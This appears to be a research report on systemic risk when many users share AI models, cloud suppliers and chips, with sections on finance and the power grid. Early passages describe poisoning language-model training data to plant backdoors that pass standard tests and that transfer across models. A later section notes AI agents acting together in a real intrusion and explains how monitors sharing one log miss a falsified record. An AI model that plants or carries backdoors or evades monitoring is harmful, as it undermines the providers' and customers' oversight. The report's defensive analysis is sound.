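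The attack sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005 percent of the text was corrupt. That is about 500,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. This similarity doesn't confirm the earlier finding. All three models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of corrupt documents from the effect of their share of the text.

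*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. Its corrupted text made models favour one name over another. After further training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of this bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. The two experiments differ in the behaviour tested, the model sizes and the later training, so neither shows what would happen in a leading commercial model with far more parameters.

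Repair could be slow because someone must first discover the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' corrupted models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor. After finding it, a provider could return to an older model, but that would help only if the older model was not trained on the same corrupt documents. Otherwise the provider would have to train the behaviour out or build a new model.

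### Does an attack on one model work on others?

If rival providers collect the same corrupted web pages, those pages could plant a backdoor in several of their models. When Souly and colleagues added malicious examples to the later training of one of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of examples. Hu and colleagues' attack worked even though they designed it without using details of the model or its later training.

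It's less certain that malicious text that works on one finished model will work on another. Capable models often give the same wrong answers to exam questions, so a shared weakness is plausible, but those errors don't show that the models would follow the same hidden instructions. A customer who keeps a second model as a backup would need to test it against the same attacks.

### The LiteLLM attacks

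LiteLLM is a free software library that lets an application use more than 100 models through one interface. It can make switching providers easier, but it also makes customers of competing providers depend on the same library. Attackers released malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

The first attack came on 24 March, when two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys appeared on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install software written in Python. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 downloads during the attack. Downloads of the malicious versions equaled about 46 percent of that number, presumably because many systems install the newest version automatically.

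The library was itself a victim of an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems. Its automated build system had installed a compromised version of the tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. PyPI warns that attackers can use keys stolen from one project's users to compromise further projects, then steal keys from those projects' users. This contagion can grow if each compromised project leads to the compromise of more than one other on average.

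Estimates of the damage vary widely. The security company CloudSEK linked more than 2,500 organisations to the March attack but, according to SecurityWeek, warned that this figure was a reconstruction of who was exposed, not a count of confirmed victims. Another security company, SOCRadar, thinks most of them were affected earlier, probably through Trivy. Mercor, a recruitment company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, according to Infobae's *Hackers roban datos de voz y reconocimiento facial en startup de reclutamiento* (2026). Mercor did not confirm whether the attackers took users' data.

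A second malicious release followed on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded it about 49,000 times and that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours. The attacker checked which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals sometimes run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill.

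The table also draws on LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and the company's later account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first known warning | 79 minutes | Just under 80 minutes |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI; about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM | 1 hour 44 minutes |
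| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy) | Safe | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Publicly confirmed victims | At least one, Mercor | None by 26 October |

PyPI's longer figure for March is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the site and measured the time from upload to quarantine. The download counts don't show how many companies were affected, since one automated system can download the same package many times. The Docker image was safe in March because it used fixed versions of its components, but in October the attackers also replaced the image itself, so that precaution no longer protected everyone.

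Removing the malicious package took hours, but recovery took longer. LiteLLM paused releases after the March attack and published a new clean version six days later, on 30 March. Users had to replace every password and key that an infected computer could reach, because a stolen key can keep working after the malware is removed. The October malware also looked for login files for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. A company that used one of these as a backup for another might have had to replace the keys to both at the same time.

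### An attack on the provider itself

An attacker inside a model provider could alter a model and reach every customer who uses that version. If the provider noticed and had a clean copy, it might restore that copy in about a day, roughly the time OpenAI took to restore the earlier GPT-4o. But a hidden change could pass ordinary tests, as the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' models did, and the provider might not know which of its older copies were clean.

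Attackers can also alter model files that companies download and run themselves, a risk described in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. The provider cannot repair these files centrally, so each company must find and replace its own copy.

The theft of a model may not affect customers immediately, since the original keeps running. But the provider can't recall the stolen copy, and the thief can test attacks on it in private before using them against the provider's customers. To stop those attacks, the provider would have to strengthen its defences or replace the model, and training a replacement could take months.

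### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems that find software flaws can help defenders, but they can also help attackers by lowering *C*, the cost of developing an attack. If *C* falls from $1 million to $100,000 in the earlier example, a product becomes worth attacking at 10,000 users instead of 100,000, so using an unpopular product would give less protection. Attackers can also run many copies of a system at once. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had acted together in a real intrusion.

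Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before releasing software, and one repair to a shared library can protect all of its users. If attackers find a given flaw at an average rate *a* and defenders at a rate *d*, independently of each other, the chance that attackers find it first is

*a* / (*a* + *d*).

If attackers and defenders work at the same rate, attackers win half of these races. If AI makes only the defenders five times faster, attackers win 17 percent. If it makes both sides five times faster, attackers still win half, but both sides find the existing flaws sooner.

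Finding a flaw before attackers do helps defenders only if users install the patch. The average number of known but unpatched flaws on a user's system equals the number found per month multiplied by the average number of months each takes to patch. If users take half a month to install each patch, a system has one unpatched flaw on average when two are found each month, and five when ten are found. Faster discovery can therefore increase the danger for a while unless users also install patches faster.

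Installing updates quickly is also risky, because a malicious release spreads the same way as a fix. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new versions, and a three-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. That delay would also have left any newly fixed flaw open for three more days, so PyPI recommends exempting security updates.

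## Finance: shared suppliers and simultaneous selling

Banks and trading firms use the same models and software libraries as other businesses, but they also owe one another money and own many of the same shares and loans. A fault at one supplier can therefore harm a bank that has never used it. Payments or trading may stop, many firms may make the same wrong decision, or investments in AI companies may lose value. The best-measured failures of automated trading date from 2010 and 2012 and involved ordinary software, so they are better evidence about automation than about language models.

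### When payments stop

If a bank uses an AI model to check outgoing payments for fraud and the model provider has an outage, the bank has to hold the payments or send them unchecked. Holding them is safer for that bank, but other banks are counting on the money to make their own payments.

In an invented example, Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes Bank C the same amount, and so does C to A. Each bank has only $10 million in cash, which is normally enough because the same cash can go round the circle ten times. If A's checks fail, it can receive money but not send any. B pays its $10 million to C, and C adds its own $10 million and pays $20 million to A. Only $30 million of the $300 million has moved, so a fault at one bank has blocked 90 percent of the payments.

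A central bank can limit this kind of contagion by lending during the day. A $90 million loan to B would let both B and C pay in full. But if all three banks rely on the same model provider and it goes down, none of them can send payments, and a loan doesn't help because their automated payment checks still aren't working. Payments can also stop this way without AI, as in 2022, when a telecom outage in Canada cut off debit payments across the country.

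Trading can nearly stop in a similar way. Firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares would probably withdraw their offers if they lost the model they used to set prices. Anyone who had to sell then would find few buyers, and even a modest sale could lower the price sharply.

### When many firms make the same decision

If lenders share a model that underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan, they all have a reason to make more of those loans. The mistake can stay hidden while the economy is growing. When borrowers stop paying, the lenders discover it at the same time and all want to sell similar loans. Prices then fall for everyone who owns such loans, including lenders that never used the model.

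Borrowed money makes the selling worse. Let *A* be the value of an investor's holdings and *L* its leverage, which is that value divided by the investor's own money. If prices fall by a fraction *d*, an investor who wants to return to the same leverage must sell holdings worth

(*L* − 1)*dA*.

Suppose an investor owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of debt, so its leverage is 5. A 2 percent fall in prices reduces the value of the shares to $98 million and the investor's own money to $18 million. To keep its leverage at 5, the investor can hold only $90 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million. An investor without debt would not have to sell anything. If the sale pushes prices down again, the leveraged investor has to sell more, and so do other leveraged investors with the same shares.

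### When AI companies lose value

A failure at a chip maker or model provider can also hurt its investors and lenders directly. Suppose a lender lends $70 million against accelerators worth $100 million. If their price halves and the borrower then defaults, the lender recovers at most $50 million, so it loses at least $20 million. Leveraged investors who lose money on AI shares may sell other assets to repay their debts, which spreads the losses to companies unrelated to AI.

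The effect on loans secured by AI accelerators depends on which supplier fails. If a foundry stopped production, installed accelerators would become scarce and probably more valuable, so these loans might be safer even as chip designers' shares collapsed. If a large model provider went bankrupt, the sale of its accelerators could lower their price and make other loans secured by accelerators riskier.

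A bank that both buys from and finances the same AI company, as BNP Paribas does with Mistral, could lose the service and money at the same time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and largely recovered within half an hour. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, says investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe and sellers were having difficulty finding buyers. One institution then began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It was selling the contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect the value of shares it already owned.

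The institution used a program that was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 9,000. But high volume doesn't necessarily mean that many investors want to buy. Fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

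The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, describes how the fall in futures prices spread to the stock market. The futures fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Many firms' automatic trading systems then paused because prices had moved so sharply, which left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from the securities' values moments earlier.

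At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and by about 3 p.m. most securities were back near their normal prices. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems can turn one large sale into disruption across several markets within minutes, and that a short pause in trading can help. It provides little evidence about whether language models would place similar orders, because the selling program followed a fixed rule. A model that considered the price might have stopped selling sooner, but several models that all treated the fall as bad news might have started selling too.

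Prices also recovered quickly because most of the companies' businesses were unharmed. After a long foundry shutdown, investors would have good reasons to value many companies less, and a pause in trading would not restore the old prices.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. Customer orders eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered a known defect in Knight's router, the software that sent orders to exchanges, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a university copy of the regulator's announcement. The router could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

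In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC. This left Knight with unwanted positions: net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its loss was about 7 percent of the combined value of those positions. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

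Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, its system sent 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate control just before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it. At its average rate, the router would have made about 15,000 trades in its first ten seconds, so even a crude comparison with the 212 incoming orders could have revealed the fault.

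Knight's failure resembles the danger from AI agents more closely than the flash crash does. Knight had given software the authority to trade, the software placed wrong orders at high speed, and nobody stopped it in time. But the fault was in Knight's own system, and Knight bore most of the loss. If ten large firms had rented the same order router, all ten might have needed emergency money on the same morning. A shared language model could do similar damage only if many firms let it place orders without an independent limit on order size.

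### Do AI systems trade alike?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI traders would sell simultaneously. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hansen and Lee (2025) that used language models to repeat a laboratory test of herding, the tendency to copy other traders. Each trader receives a private clue about a share and can see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own clues in 61 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the financial professionals in the original experiment. The models followed the crowd against their own clue in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals.

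The models copied others more often when instructed to maximise profits. They still missed most opportunities to profit from copying, and they also copied more often when doing so was unprofitable. A firm's instructions may therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

Models can also make the same mistake without copying one another, so low rates of herding are only partly reassuring. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, about a quarter of the models' decisions became outright errors, even though the instructions still stated the correct probabilities in full. Ross and colleagues found a similar weakness in their simulated market, where the same false comments misled the model traders.

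Evidence from real financial firms is weaker. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate that AI could make losses in extreme market conditions 18 to 54 percent larger. The estimate comes from the multiplier

1/(1 − *r*), where *r* = φρβ/λ′.

φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation of their trading signals, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values that AI systems predict, and λ′ is the effect of trading on prices. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54.

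These results come from a model, not from observed losses. Meng and Chen base their estimate of φ on the growing similarity of investors' portfolios, which could have causes other than AI. It is also puzzling that a smaller λ′ makes the extra losses larger in this formula, because a smaller λ′ means that a trade moves the price less, which would normally calm a sell-off.

The researchers also tested the idea on 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024. Among managers they classified as AI users, the spread of returns was 1.08 times as wide in stressed markets as in calm ones. Among the other managers, it was 1.41 times as wide. This fits the theory that AI users make similar errors in all conditions, but the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

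*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) examines 809 US financial institutions and concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". The study counts a bank as an AI user if its regulatory filings mention generative AI, and its main network treats banks of similar size as connected. A bank tended to be more profitable when similar banks used AI. However, a boom that favoured large banks could produce the same pattern, and the study has no data on whether the banks' models made the same errors.

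### What supervisors have found

Supervisors broadly agree about what could go wrong. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report identified four main weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor control over models and data. Its 2025 report on how to monitor these risks found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked good data. Supervisors need that data because they can't judge how easily a supplier could be replaced without knowing which banks use it, for what purpose, and what they would use instead.

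The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the committee identified concentration among suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The committee also considered the danger that banks or traders using similar models would make the same mistakes. Later in 2025 it gave more attention to AI investment, warning that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the industry was starting to rely more on debt.

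The International Monetary Fund focused on trading, arguing in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers took a broader view in December 2025, listing concentration, similar models, speed and excessive trust in AI among the features that could increase systemic risk. They suggested stronger trading halts and changes to capital and liquidity rules. The bodies differ more in emphasis and proposed remedies than in the dangers they describe.

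In a survey published by UK authorities in November 2024, about three-quarters of financial firms were already using AI and another tenth planned to within three years, as Shelby reports. Foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous. These figures don't establish how badly a bank would suffer if it lost a model.

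The survey suggests that in 2024 most firms still had people involved in important decisions, though its data are now old for such a fast-changing technology. It also counts a tool that drafts emails and one that approves loans as one use each. Meng and Chen cite a finding that about 91 percent of hedge funds use AI tools or plan to. That figure also combines minor and important uses, and a fund that summarises news with a chatbot stands to lose much less in an outage than one that lets AI trade.

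### A loss that more agents cannot dilute

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, give the most detailed mathematical account of these risks. They start with many agents that use the same model. Each agent has small losses of its own, and a fault in the shared model occasionally harms all of them. As with correlated errors, averaging over more agents smooths out the separate losses but not the shared ones.

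They measure danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Let *p* be the chance of a shared fault in a given period, *M* the loss it causes per agent, and μ the average of each agent's other losses. For a very large group, the average loss per agent in the worst 5 percent of periods is

*Mp*/0.05 + μ, if *p* is no more than 0.05.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, *M* is 1, *p* is 0.03 and μ is 0.15. The shared fault occurs in 3 percent of periods, all of them among the worst 5 percent, so it is present in three-fifths of the worst periods. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75, while the average loss over all periods is only 0.18. They simulated groups of up to 2,048 agents and got 0.752, which confirms the algebra but not the values chosen for *M*, *p* and μ.

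Those numbers make a big difference. Keeping *M* at 1 and μ at 0.15 gives:

| Chance of a shared fault in a period | Average loss in all periods | Average loss in the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.151 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

If the chance of a shared fault is 0.1 percent, bad periods are only slightly worse than ordinary ones by this measure. At 3 percent, they are about four times as costly. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their parameters are illustrative and that nobody has yet estimated them from real use. Their result is a good reason not to count agents as independent when they share a model, but it doesn't measure the size of the danger. A measure based on the worst 5 percent of periods can also make a very rare catastrophe look small.

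Using different models may not remove the danger. In another version, the agents share no model but respond to one another. If each agent passes on a fraction *h* of the others' average loss, the group's losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*), the same form as the total in the contagion model. If *h* also rises under stress, all the agents do worse at the same time even though their original errors are unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in *h* a conjecture, and the herding experiments have not tested it.

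### Can monitoring stop irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. Suppose an agent has permission to make a payment that nobody can recover, and such payments go badly wrong at an average rate of *q* a year. The chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

1 − *e*^(−*qT*).

If one disaster is expected every hundred years, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5 percent. Extra monitoring has no effect, because the formula doesn't include the number of people or programs watching the agent. Only a change that lowers *q*, such as removing the agent's permission to make large payments, reduces the danger.

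This result follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that the harmful action takes no time and that its rate doesn't depend on monitoring, so reviewers have no chance to stop it. If a payment instead takes an hour to become final, a reviewer can cancel it before then. If reviewers caught 90 percent of the disastrous payments, the ten-year risk in the example would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent.

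Nagaraj and Lee accept this point but classify a mandatory delay as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call a delay. Monitoring may be useless against an instant payment unless the payment is delayed, and the delay achieves little if nobody checks the payment before it goes through.

Nagaraj and Lee treat a completed trade as irreversible, which is why trading firms set hard limits that block excessive orders before they reach an exchange. Such a limit would have protected Knight Capital. But Knight made millions of trades over 45 minutes, so someone who noticed the problem after one minute could have prevented most of the later trades, even though they could not have undone the first ones. Exchanges also cancelled some trades after the flash crash, so whether a trade is final depends partly on the market's rules.

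Extra monitors help less when they share a weakness. Five programs that read the same activity log will all miss an attack that falsifies the log.

### Rules for critical third parties

A critical third party is an outside supplier whose failure could threaten a whole financial system. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their technology, report serious incidents and manage the risks from suppliers. Shelby explains that these duties apply to AI systems that support financial services in the same way as to other technology.

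DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of critical technology suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, and no company was on it mainly because it provides foundation models. But Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so the authorities can examine some model services indirectly.

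The authorities can demand information from a named supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with their requests, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. They can't force it to follow a recommendation, but they can publicise its refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

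The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical, and the financial regulators can then set rules for them, investigate them and give them directions. The regulators published the rules in November 2024, but their powers apply only to designated suppliers. Shelby, writing in July 2026, named no designated supplier and noted that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies. Until the Treasury designates a model provider, UK regulators have to act mainly through the banks that use it.

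That approach assumes that a bank understands and controls the technology it uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft funded, argues that this assumption often fails. A bank may not know a model's weaknesses, and the developer who does may not know how the bank uses it. Direct oversight could combine their knowledge if the regulator has enough staff who understand both the model and its use.

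Rules designed for outages can also miss a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. UK firms must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they can accept for each important service, and they often express it as a length of time. Shelby gives the example of a lending model that becomes less accurate as a bank takes on a new kind of customer. The service never goes offline, so it never exceeds a time limit. The bank would also need to set a limit on errors and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers do.

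The strongest power, ordering banks to leave a model provider, may be the hardest to use. If every bank had to leave at once, the remaining providers might not have the capacity to serve them all. An order with a year's notice would be safer, but it would do little about an urgent fault. Neither regime is designed to supervise TSMC, because it doesn't supply technology services to banks, even though the banks' AI suppliers depend on its chips.

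## Electricity, communications and logistics

Companies that supply electricity, communications and transport use AI mainly for forecasting and office work, so an outage at a model provider would probably slow them down before it stopped them. Data centres pose a more immediate danger to the power grid, because data centres drawing thousands of megawatts in total have switched off at once. Ordinary software faults and cyberattacks have also shut down ports, phone networks and car factories for days or weeks. No AI model caused any of these failures, but some could happen in much the same way if an AI model were involved.

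### What still works without AI

| Sector | Forecasting and office work | Direct control | What continues if AI models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Predicting demand, wind and sunshine; planning repairs | Mostly human operators and equipment that follows fixed rules | Power stations and lines; operators return to older forecasts |
| Communications | Predicting traffic; sorting alarms; answering customers | Mostly routers that follow fixed rules; some AI adjustment of radio equipment | Calls and data, though engineers may take longer to find faults |
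| Logistics | Predicting orders; planning routes; reading shipping documents | Some warehouse robots and a few driverless lorries | Vehicles and cranes with human operators; robots whose models run on site |

A wrong forecast usually costs money before it causes a failure, because grid operators keep spare generation ready. That protection weakens if neighbouring grids share a forecasting model. Suppose five grids each misjudge demand by about 500 megawatts. If their errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the combined error is typically about 1,100 megawatts. If all five underestimate demand, the combined error is about 2,500 megawatts, and none of them has spare electricity to sell to the others.

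Direct control leaves less time to correct errors. When a power line failed in Virginia in July 2026, protective relays disconnected it in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds (Wharton, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, 2026). That is too little time for a relay to query a large model in a distant data centre. Relays and similar equipment generally run on older chips. Phones and some newer network equipment need advanced ones, so a halt at the foundries would affect repairs and expansion first.

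The three sectors also depend on each other. Phone masts and ports need electricity, grid engineers need phones to coordinate repairs, and backup generators eventually need lorries to bring more diesel. In the coupled-network model, a node fails as soon as its partner does. Real companies have batteries and fuel tanks, which can delay the next failure by hours or days.

### Data centres that disconnect together

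On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, but the fault was still there. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

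Data centres switch to backup power when the voltage drops. Many return to the grid within moments, but some count the dips and stay on backup power if there are too many. The limit is typically three dips in a minute, after which somebody has to reconnect the data centre by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres.

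Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that the loss was spread across about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, with each point losing between 2 and 85 megawatts. This was mainly a common-cause failure, in which the same dips reached many data centres with similar protection. Each owner had a good reason to protect its computers, but the owners' combined response created a problem for the grid.

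When many users disconnect suddenly, power stations produce more electricity than the remaining users need, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off equipment that had been keeping it up. Nobody lost power, but NERC warned that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so many users.

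A larger event followed in the same region on 22 July 2026. A conductor pulled free from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect about a minute later, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states. PJM put the total loss of demand at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two preliminary figures. That was more than a fifth of the demand in the local utility's area.

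The second wave was contagion, because the first disconnections caused it. It was 37 percent as large as the first, so the cascade was already shrinking. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. Their computers could keep running on backup power, so customers of an AI service might not have noticed. But the 2026 loss was about two and a half times the 2024 loss, and a fault that hit more data centres at once could leave operators much less room to respond.

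AI training can also disturb the grid even when every data centre stays connected. Thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists strong swings in demand within seconds among the threats from large computing sites.

### What NERC has required since

NERC first issued recommendations in September 2025. The responses showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC also examined about 33,300 megawatts of working data centres and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that demand would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity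 demand*.

In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August, but the actions were not mandatory and there was no penalty for leaving them undone, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year and asked for a plan for a second set by 1 March 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October, as Walton reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM each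 sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

The first standards cover connection requirements and the data planners need to model each site. They do not set a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which PJM expects to be required in 2027. The first set therefore would not directly forbid disconnections like those in Virginia in 2024. The standards would also apply only to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Many of the connection points that dropped out in 2024 were smaller than that, although one site can have several connection points.

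The data centre industry wants rules that reflect what its equipment can do and don't single out one kind of user. Its concern about equipment is reasonable, because a computer that stays connected through a deep voltage dip could shut down or suffer damage. But a data centre could run on its batteries during the dip and return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers, as many already do.

### The Iberian blackout

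Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the association of European grid operators that set up the panel, attributes the collapse to several interacting weaknesses in how the grid controlled voltage and does not list AI as a cause.

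Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

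Earlier that day, operators had calmed two episodes of swinging power flows by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, several large renewable plants reduced their output, and the voltage rose further. The grid then collapsed in less than half a minute, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

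| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | High voltage disconnects 355 megawatts of generation near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France disconnect |
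| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The second loss in Virginia was much smaller than the first, but in Spain each of the three losses was larger than the one before. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose at other plants and they disconnected too. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Spain also let voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, the highest level at which some generators were required to stay connected, so those generators had no margin.

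Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand. Only about 58 percent of its capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some of it during the earlier swings. Automatic systems then cut off customers as designed, but this response was meant for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade caused by rising voltage.

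The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also suggest that more inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) therefore rejects the popular claim that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the blackout. The way many renewable plants controlled voltage did contribute to it, but plants can often change that without producing less electricity.

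### How the blackout reached the phones, and the phones slowed recovery

In the Iberian blackout, phone networks failed more slowly than the grid because masts have batteries. The share of usable mobile connections in Spain fell from over 90 percent to 40 percent by 3 p.m., according to Ookla figures in TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*. Batteries at Portuguese masts last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. In a 12-hour power cut, those masts would be off for between four and ten hours.

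Six to eight hours after the power failed, customers of the Portuguese operator NOS were twice as likely to have lost service as customers of MEO, which had more batteries, and Digi customers were six times as likely, according to Ookla's analysis in The Portugal News (2025). Emergency calls from fixed lines became very difficult in Portugal, but calls still got through where at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

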